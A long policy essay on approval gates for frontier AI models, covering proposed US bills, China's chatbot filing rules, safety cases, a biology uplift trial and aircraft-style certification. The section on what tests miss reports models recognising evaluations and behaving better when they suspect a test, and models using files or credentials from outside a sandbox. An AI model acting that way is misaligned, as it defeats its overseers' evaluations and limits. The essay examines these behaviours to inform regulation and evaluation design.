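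The United States applied the same default rule to drugs from 1938 to 1962. The rule protects developers from a reviewer who never answers, and a 60-day maximum is much shorter than Flow's 26 months. But it also lets an understaffed agency approve models by accident. If the rules let the NSA decide when a submission is complete, it might also get around its deadline by calling submissions incomplete, as drug reviewers did. The default is easier to defend for a model that runs on its developer's servers than for one whose weights the developer plans to publish.

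Anthropic's draft bill goes furthest in putting the burden of proof on the government. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The policy framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its bill grants that power, but on terms that would make it hard to use against Anthropic.

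The Fable episode is a useful test of the two bills that would make the government justify a suspension. Under Anthropic's draft, an official with an unpublished report of one narrow jailbreak would probably have failed to convince a judge. The FRONTIER Act would have allowed a provisional order for up to 45 days, two and a half times as long as the real suspension. The Act might not have brought Fable back any sooner, but Anthropic would have learned on the first day what it was supposed to fix. The government might also have avoided the Act, because it would be the only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and officials could say that their export controls rested on some other ground.

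OpenAI has called for mandatory testing too, though its position has shifted. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government require licences and tests for models above a certain capability level. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. A company can consistently support mandatory testing but oppose mandatory approval, because agreeing to produce evidence doesn't commit it to withholding a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

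Other proposals are weaker or stricter than these four. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would put voluntary testing agreements into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and require developers of other advanced models to get a new federal department's authorisation before building them and its approval before deploying them (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). A gate before development covers risks that arise inside the company, such as theft of the weights, which a gate before sale comes too late to prevent.

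None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models and sees support in both parties, but a Republican president could still veto any bill. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models. These rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would override much of them.

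### China's gate for public chatbots

China requires a company to pass a security assessment and file its generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public, if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued the rule as part of interim measures in July 2023.

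The company submits a security assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. It may do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The provincial office of the CAC reviews the file and passes it to the national office, which makes the final decision. This "filing", as it is officially called, works as an approval gate rather than a notification because the company has to wait for the CAC to accept it. The measures set no deadline after which the company may launch without an answer. By March 2025 the CAC had accepted 346 services.

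The tests are unusually concrete. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that lists 31 risks and sets pass rates for them. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document specifies the following results.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
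| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions must include subjects such as China's political system and history, so the chatbot has to discuss them acceptably.

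These pass marks suit some harms much better than others. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for rudeness or factual errors but would be a poor standard for dangerous instructions. If a model answers 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse, a user who tries 14 phrasings of a forbidden question has about an even chance of getting an answer, assuming the attempts are independent. The listed risks mostly concern a model's output, such as content that subverts state power, discriminates or infringes someone's rights, whereas the American bills focus mostly on what a model enables people to do. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights for download.

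China publishes what a company has to show, but the United States does not. Both countries keep the test questions secret, which makes sense because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. Publishing the pass mark is much less risky.

### Would a gate violate free speech?

Free-speech critics of approval fear a gate like China's. The first risks on its list of 31 concern "core socialist values", and a company can't launch a chatbot unless the government accepts its politics. Londoño thinks the danger of political retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. An official who can block a model can also hint that certain answers would speed up its release.

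Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the system because it lacked procedural protections. A state that licenses films must prove that a film is unprotected before banning it, must go to court quickly to seek the ban, and may hold the film back only briefly while a judge decides. For speech, the Constitution therefore puts the burden of proof on the government and makes permission the default, which is the opposite of drug law.

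Software is harder to classify. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, partly because cryptographers use code to explain their ideas to one another. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the case was resolved. The case for treating a model's weights as speech is weaker than it is for source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. It is stronger for the model's answers, but American courts have not settled how far those count as protected speech.

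The best reply to the objection is that reviewers can test a model's abilities without judging its opinions. They can check whether it can break into a hospital's network, for example, without learning or asking about its politics. The executive order, the FRONTIER Act and the Gottheimer bill all focus on dangers of this kind. I find this reply persuasive when the gate's criteria are public, but less so when the benchmark is classified, because outsiders then have to trust the government's claim that the test covers only hacking.

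 This matters in practice, since a developer who suspected a political motive would have no published standard to hold officials to.

If courts treated models like films, some of the bills would hold up better than others. Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* rules, because the government must persuade a judge before it stops anything. The FRONTIER Act lets an official act first but limits the time and makes the official justify the order. The American AI Security Act would be the most open to challenge, because a developer has to satisfy an intelligence agency before release.

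### Would it reward the government's friends?

Favouritism is the more immediate worry, because critics already cite examples. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that refused to allow certain uses of their technology. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that nobody can tell whether a secret process treats companies equally.

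Secrecy can also favour large companies unintentionally. Companies that have seen the framework can design their next model to satisfy it, while others have to guess what it requires. Critics told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*) that Washington may be choosing who gets a head start. Open-source developers were largely missing from the preview, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), though Nvidia, which supports open models, sent staff.

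Another problem in the Fable case is that the evidence came from another company. Amazon competes with Anthropic by developing its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. There is no good evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith. However, a rival acting in bad faith could send officials a similar report, and under the present arrangements the accused company might have to shut down its product before seeing the case against it in writing.

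Supporters of a statutory gate can fairly reply that the government did all this without one. It already had export controls, and it needed only a phone call or a letter to delay GPT-5.6. A law could require written reasons, hold every developer to the same published standard and let a court review the decision, which would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. Londoño, who dislikes approval regimes, also wants Congress to set clear limits.

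That reply works only if the law closes off the informal routes. If Congress created an approval gate and left export controls and private requests as they are, officials would have one more way to pressure a company. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both try to prevent this by making their own procedure the only lawful way to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Neither could easily stop the White House from asking a company to wait, and a company that depends on government contracts and goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

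## Can a developer demonstrate that an AI model is safe enough?

A published standard is useful only if developers can show that their models meet it. They can already produce good evidence for narrow claims, such as that a safeguard blocks a known attack, but nobody can yet show, with anything like the reliability of a drug trial, that a new frontier model won't contribute to a catastrophe. The best a developer can do is set out its whole argument, in what engineers call a safety case, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

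### Piper Alpha, Nimrod and the safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as that an oil platform is safe enough to operate. The operator divides this into sub-claims that would together make it true, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions behind the argument. One sub-claim might be that the crew can escape a fire. The operator could cite evacuation drills as evidence and state the assumption that helicopters can land.

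That assumption failed on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and colleagues who did not know this started the pump. Fuel escaped and caught fire, and the smoke kept helicopters away. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to demonstrate to the regulator that they had found and controlled the major hazards. Some British industries already did something similar, and regulations in 1992 made it compulsory offshore. An operator must now get the regulator to accept this demonstration, called a safety case, before it can run an installation. It has to show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, since proving that there are none would be impossible.

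A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case was barely a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". He thought a careful analysis would have revealed the danger, and suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risks. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date has the same temptation to start from the conclusion that its model is safe.

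Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. The company makes eight numbered claims about the danger that its models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, divides several into sub-claims, and lists limitations. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, none of which is stated more strongly than "unlikely".

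Like repeated weak tests, four weak arguments can add up to a strong conclusion only if their errors are independent. They could all fail for the same reason, such as the model being good at hiding what it is doing. A reviewer should therefore spend at least as much time on how the arguments might fail together as on each one alone.

### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that offering its model to the public will not significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon that could kill many people. A short safety case might look like this.

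| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer knows how a novice might misuse the model | A review by biosecurity specialists | Someone finds a route that the specialists did not consider |
| 2. Even without safeguards, the model gives novices little practical help | Written tests, expert ratings and a laboratory trial | Testers do not draw out the model's full ability, or the trial is too small |
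| 3. The safeguards block dangerous help | Attacks on the safeguards by hired experts | Someone discovers a new jailbreak after release |
| 4. Novices cannot get the model without its safeguards | Security tests and checks on customers with special access | A thief copies the weights, or an approved customer misuses the model |
| 5. The first four will stay true | Monitoring and repeated tests | New tools let the same model do more |

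The developer needs the first and last of the five sub-claims, plus either the second or both the third and fourth. If it relies on safeguards, four sub-claims must all hold. If those four are independent, a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each can be only about 81 per cent sure of all of them. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each.

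Anthropic no longer relies on the second sub-claim for its strongest models. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give this kind of help, and released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.) In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic again treats the model as having this ability, but says nobody can be fully confident that it does. The company believes its safeguards make the risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible".

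Anthropic has in effect put the burden of proof on itself, because it applies stricter protection when the model's ability is in doubt. A developer that publishes its model's weights could not rely on safeguards, since users could remove them. It would have to show that the model itself gives little help.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test that sub-claim directly by giving some novices an AI model and seeing whether they do better in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI,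 and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The participants worked alone and without instruction, four hours a day, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a type of virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

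Five people without AI (6.6 per cent) and four with it (5.2 per cent) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis designed after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible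 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Participants also underused the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. There were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

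The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so nobody showed that they could carry out a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design, and registering the main outcome in advance left little room to adjust the result.

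Suppose a law allowed a release only if the developer showed that its model would not double a novice's chance of success. This trial would not meet that standard, because its interval extends well beyond two. If the government instead had to prove that the model gave significant help, it would fail on the same data, so the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

A regulator could conclude even less about a newer model. Participants had access to models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and to GPT-5 for the last two weeks, all of which were well behind the frontier by November 2026. If the trial had found a large effect, the regulator could reasonably have assumed that stronger models would help at least as much. But a finding of little help does not justify assuming that stronger models would also help little. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate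 the worst case or what people could do with added tools.

The regulator could reuse the design, and could treat the five successes among 76 people as a rough guide to how novices do without AI. The trial is also good evidence that written tests can overstate how much AI helps in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was a large part of what held the laboratory group back. That would be less reassuring if automated equipment did more of the laboratory work.

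### What tests can miss

An eight-week trial is too slow and expensive to repeat for every model, so developers mostly use quicker tests. These measure what testers managed to get from a model, which may be less than it can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on questions it could have answered, so Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on versions without that training. Even these versions occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company thinks this did not affect its conclusions. Limited time or computing power can also lower a score, and a determined group could use far more. A low score is good evidence of low ability only if the testers can show that they tried hard to raise it.

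Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real sessions, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does. It would then misbehave in only 0.1 per cent of tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests would seem to show that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, when the true rate could be 1 per cent. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that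 software deliberately, but a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is probably a real improvement, since better training should have this effect, but a reviewer would want to know how much of it disappears when the model does not suspect a test.

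Written tests also become too easy for the models, a problem researchers call saturation. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that one of the company's models scored 0.574 in April 2026 on a test of practical virology questions with pictures, against an expert baseline of 0.221. A model that scored far below the experts would probably be little use to an attacker who needed expert help. But once a model scores far above them, a reviewer can learn little from a higher score about what a novice could do with its help at a laboratory bench.

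A model's abilities also depend on the tools people connect to it. Hong and colleagues point out that, since the laboratory trial, developers have built specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and planning experiments. Anyone might later give an existing model better search tools or software for checking its own work. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools, and the developer has to justify extending it to other sets.

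### The judgment on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds. The lower threshold concerns help with known weapons. A model crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could do the work without one.

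The evidence came partly from an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The teams also had trouble with the model's supporting software and tools, so the same model might do better if these were improved.

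The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. He expects a model to improve suddenly at some point, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

His first criticism is the easier one to address. Before a pivotal trial, an implant's maker must state what result will count as success. Anthropic describes the threshold clearly but has not said how many days of saved work, or what feasibility score, would show that a model had crossed it. The decision was probably right, given the low feasibility scores, but a company that decides what its results mean after seeing them can raise its threshold a little with each model without anyone intending to.

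The evidence also depends on very few people. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and the third rated it zero, so replacing one of the first two could have reversed the majority. In a separate exercise with that model, five biologists each worked with an AI specialist on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists'. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, but still placed the model below the threshold because of its weak original ideas, poor judgment and errors that only experts would catch. Those grounds are reasonable, but a regulator could have weighed the same evidence differently.

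### Why drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs and devices because the regulator can tell what the product is, knows most of what might go wrong, and can see whether the firm has run its tests. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. A brain implant meets them better, though not completely.

When a developer sells an AI model, it is hard to say what the product is. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers can also train a model further or build it into other software, and each change may alter its risks. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) points out that a law covering too many versions will stretch reviewers and lead them to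 miss real problems, while one covering too few will let risky versions escape review. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

Neuralink's implant has some of this problem too, since the company changed its software after threads pulled back from the first patient's brain. But one company controls such changes and must answer to the FDA for them. Frontier models are difficult less because they are software than because so many people can alter them.

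Harms from frontier AI are also deeply uncertain. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think that AI may be worse, because nobody can complete the list. Suppose the possible harms are mutually exclusive. The total risk is then

*p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ + *u*,

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of the *n* harms on the reviewer's list and *u* is the chance of a harm that nobody listed. If tests limited each of 20 listed harms to 0.1 per cent, together they would come to at most 2 per cent. The tests would put no limit on *u*.

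For an implant, decades of brain surgery have made *u* fairly small. Surgeons know to watch for infection and bleeding, and engineers for overheating batteries and broken wires. Before Neuralink's first operation, the FDA had reportedly worried that the implant's wires would move, and some did. Less is known about the mental effects of stimulating the brain over many years, but doctors can at least watch for them one patient at a time. Carpenter and Ezell caution that, for AI, being able to imagine a terrible outcome isn't enough to justify the strictest possible rule.

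Risks from AI can also spread beyond its users. A failed implant mainly harms the person who agreed to have it. A faulty software update could reach every patient at once, but it would still harm only people with the device. A thief who copies an AI model can run it anywhere and harm people who may never have heard of it. Even an unreleased model carries this risk, whereas a failed drug generally goes unused. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, so Carpenter and Ezell consider international agreement much more important for AI than for medicine.

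This objection is weaker than it seems, because regulators already approve some products whose risks can spread from person to person, such as live vaccines. They can do so because specialists know many of the warning signs. Harm that spreads is hardest to handle when it is also unfamiliar.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the greatest obstacles. A developer can test a model on its own computers and discard a bad result without any outsider knowing, whereas a company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant on Americans, and hospitals keep their own records of what happened. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requirements once it has approved a drug and can no longer veto it. Firms had completed only 31 per cent of the follow-up studies promised for new drugs approved in 2008 five years after approval.

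### Why it might still work

The same authors warn against ruling out approval for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could not block a drug before it was sold, and methods for testing drugs developed along with the law over most of a century. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could produce some of the missing knowledge. Training a frontier model also takes so much money and computing power that few firms can do it, and the owners of large data centres may notice when someone does. That would help a regulator find the developers, but it would do little about people who cheaply modify models afterwards.

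Competition between countries does not always weaken the rules. European drug regulation was once more lenient than American regulation, but it became stricter over time, and many observers now think it is the tougher of the two.

Better measurements could also help. The FDA often approves drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the result patients care about, such as a shrinking tumour in place of longer life. The 22 steps in the laboratory trial could serve a similar purpose. Far more novices complete an early step than a whole project, so researchers would learn more from a trial of the same size. They would first have to show that progress through the early steps predicts eventual success. They can't assume that it does, because in Hong and colleagues' trial the AI group was ahead at almost every step but no more likely to finish.

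Carpenter also considers evaluating AI with something like bank stress tests, which examine a few extreme situations and don't need thousands of similar cases. This approach suits testing a model's safeguards against attacks quite well. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a firm can release a product, so someone would still have to decide which results should block a release.

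The case for learning gradually is stronger for implants than for frontier models. A fault in an implant can show up in a handful of volunteers before thousands of patients receive the device, and BrainGate's researchers have learned this way for many years. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the worst AI risks might not allow this, because the first serious failure could create conditions that are hard to escape. They accept that such risks may call for stricter rules from the start, even though these are the risks that developers and regulators are least able to measure.

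## How should the gate be designed, and who should check the evidence?

Stricter rules from the start would help only if the approval process worked. The Boeing 737 MAX passed one of the world's most demanding approval processes, yet two crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. A legislature that wants a gate for AI has to decide where to put it, who checks the evidence, when to set the tests and what to do when the product changes. Regulators in other industries have tried most of these options.

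### Before training or before release?

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), one of the most detailed gate designs for frontier models, adapts the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical federal agency would oversee any model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, from the first plans until after release.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency must accept before the next phase |
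|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Estimates how much computing power it will use | The estimate, which determines whether the rules cover the model |
| Before training | Describes the model, predicts its abilities at several points in training, and sets out safety and security measures | The application to train |
| Training | Compares partly trained versions with the predictions, and plans the final tests | The list of requirements, the test plan and the finished model |
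| Compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement | The evidence for every requirement |
| After deployment | Repeats tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Nothing further, but it can fine the developer or revoke the certificate |

Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, but the model solves 70 per cent. The developer would have to revise its later predictions, and the agency could demand stronger security or pause the training.

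A gate at public release would come too late to prevent theft, and it would let engineers use a model inside the company for months before anyone reviewed it. Salvador therefore treats internal use as a deployment that needs its own approval, though perhaps with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. Data centres would need security that matches the abilities of the models they hold.

Salvador expects officials to detect secret training fairly easily but considers secret internal use one of the most serious unsolved problems. A company could copy a model as soon as training ended and give it to its engineers without any outsider noticing. Officials might have to rely on employees to report it. Regulators learned about Volkswagen's cheating software from an employee who ignored supervisors' instructions, so Salvador wants legal protection for people who make similar disclosures at AI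 companies.

If the gate comes before training, reviewers also have no model to test, so they can check the security measures and the plans but not how the model behaves. Predictions of the model's abilities may be wrong too, since new abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

American nuclear regulation shows the risk of leaving final approval until after construction. Utilities used to need one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never entered commercial service, after local officials decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began offering a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. An AI regulator could not copy this completely, because it is much harder to predict a model's behaviour from its training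 plan than a reactor's from its design.

A threshold based on computing power will miss more models over time, wherever the gate is placed. Salvador notes that Gopher, a leading model of 2021, was 40 times the size of Mistral-7B, which outperformed it two years later. Dangerous models may eventually fall below a fixed threshold, but if the agency keeps lowering it, the agency may receive more applications than its staff can review.

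### Boeing's delegates and the 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the nose pitched up and down. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. In the first crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

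The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out tests and inspections on its behalf. It could not easily do all the work itself. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that the agency's certification service had about 1,350 staff for some 1,600 manufacturers, and that the office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40.

In March 2016, soon after the first test flight, Boeing greatly increased the MCAS software's power to lower the plane's nose but did not submit certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Six months later, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. The agency did not receive full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

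Elias writes that in a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, almost 40 per cent of those who answered reported undue pressure. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in the 737 Max's certification to assess Boeing's plans properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). However, the panel thought delegation did not in itself compromise safety if the FAA was adequately engaged, as AVweb's *Review Panel* reports.

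That seems right but incomplete. FAA engineers who read the same partial file would also have missed the change, so taking the work away from Boeing's employees would not have been enough. But an official who noticed a problem would have had less reason to keep quiet about it than someone whose salary Boeing paid.

Congress addressed both weaknesses in December 2020. Makers of large aircraft must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including what they discover later, and face fines of up to $1 million for each failure. The FAA must approve every delegate individually, and the law bars supervisors from harassing delegates. The agency cannot delegate certain safety assessments until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. FAA staff may not receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

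The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* reports that the agency delegates less than before and brings in independent experts on more projects. The results of these changes are hard to judge because serious design faults are rare. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, a production fault that even a perfect design review would not have caught.

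Delegation would be harder with frontier AI than with aircraft. A regulator with a small staff would be tempted to rely on the developers' engineers, who know the models best, but it would have much less experience than the FAA in judging what their reports should contain.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

Private assessors can add expertise without drawing on the developer's own staff, but the PIP scandal showed how little a certifier may check when the maker hires it. An experiment tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution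 limit, and that the factories then reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that private assessment can work if the company being assessed does not control it. AI developers would be harder to audit this way because few assessors are qualified, and many of those have worked for the developers or hope to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to the US government's voluntary review. The NSA's director sets the hacking benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts, and they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

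The extra step would take time, though the federation considers this manageable. It would also make the reviewers more independent of industry than of the government, because the Defense Department would choose the centres and the NSA belongs to that department. A centre could probably correct a badly designed test, but it would be in a weak position to resist a political decision about a particular company.

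The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends funding a public agency through mandatory industry fees, to keep reviewers independent, and giving it a budget comparable to those of other safety regulators. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff in 2023. The AI Now Institute says that fees have given the FDA enough resources for its reviews, but warns that the companies paying them gain leverage because the agency must regularly account to them for its budget.

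American drug companies have paid such fees since 1992, in exchange for targets on how quickly the FDA reviews applications. Reviews became faster, but Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Difficult applications may be more likely to take until the deadline, which could explain part of the difference, but rushed reviews are also a plausible cause.

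A legislature can reduce the companies' leverage by setting the fee in law and giving them no say in how the agency spends it. Some leverage would remain in frontier AI, where very few developers would pay. If five paid equal shares, losing one would cost the agency a fifth of its fee income. Taxpayers could fund the agency instead, but then a hostile legislature could weaken the gate by cutting the budget.

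### Fixing the tests before the results exist

If a developer chooses its tests after seeing the results, it can report only the good ones. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that runs 20 independent versions of the test has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A reviewer who sees only that pass would be misled about the model's safety. Agreeing in advance on which tests count and requiring the developer to report every result prevents this.

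Publishing the pass mark also protects the developer, since a regulator can't easily raise a published mark because a minister dislikes the company. The developer can't lower it to meet a launch date either.

Medical research suggests that registering a trial's main outcome in advance can have a large effect on the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when registration was required, only 2 of 25 did. Registration was probably part of the reason, though other changes in medicine may have contributed.

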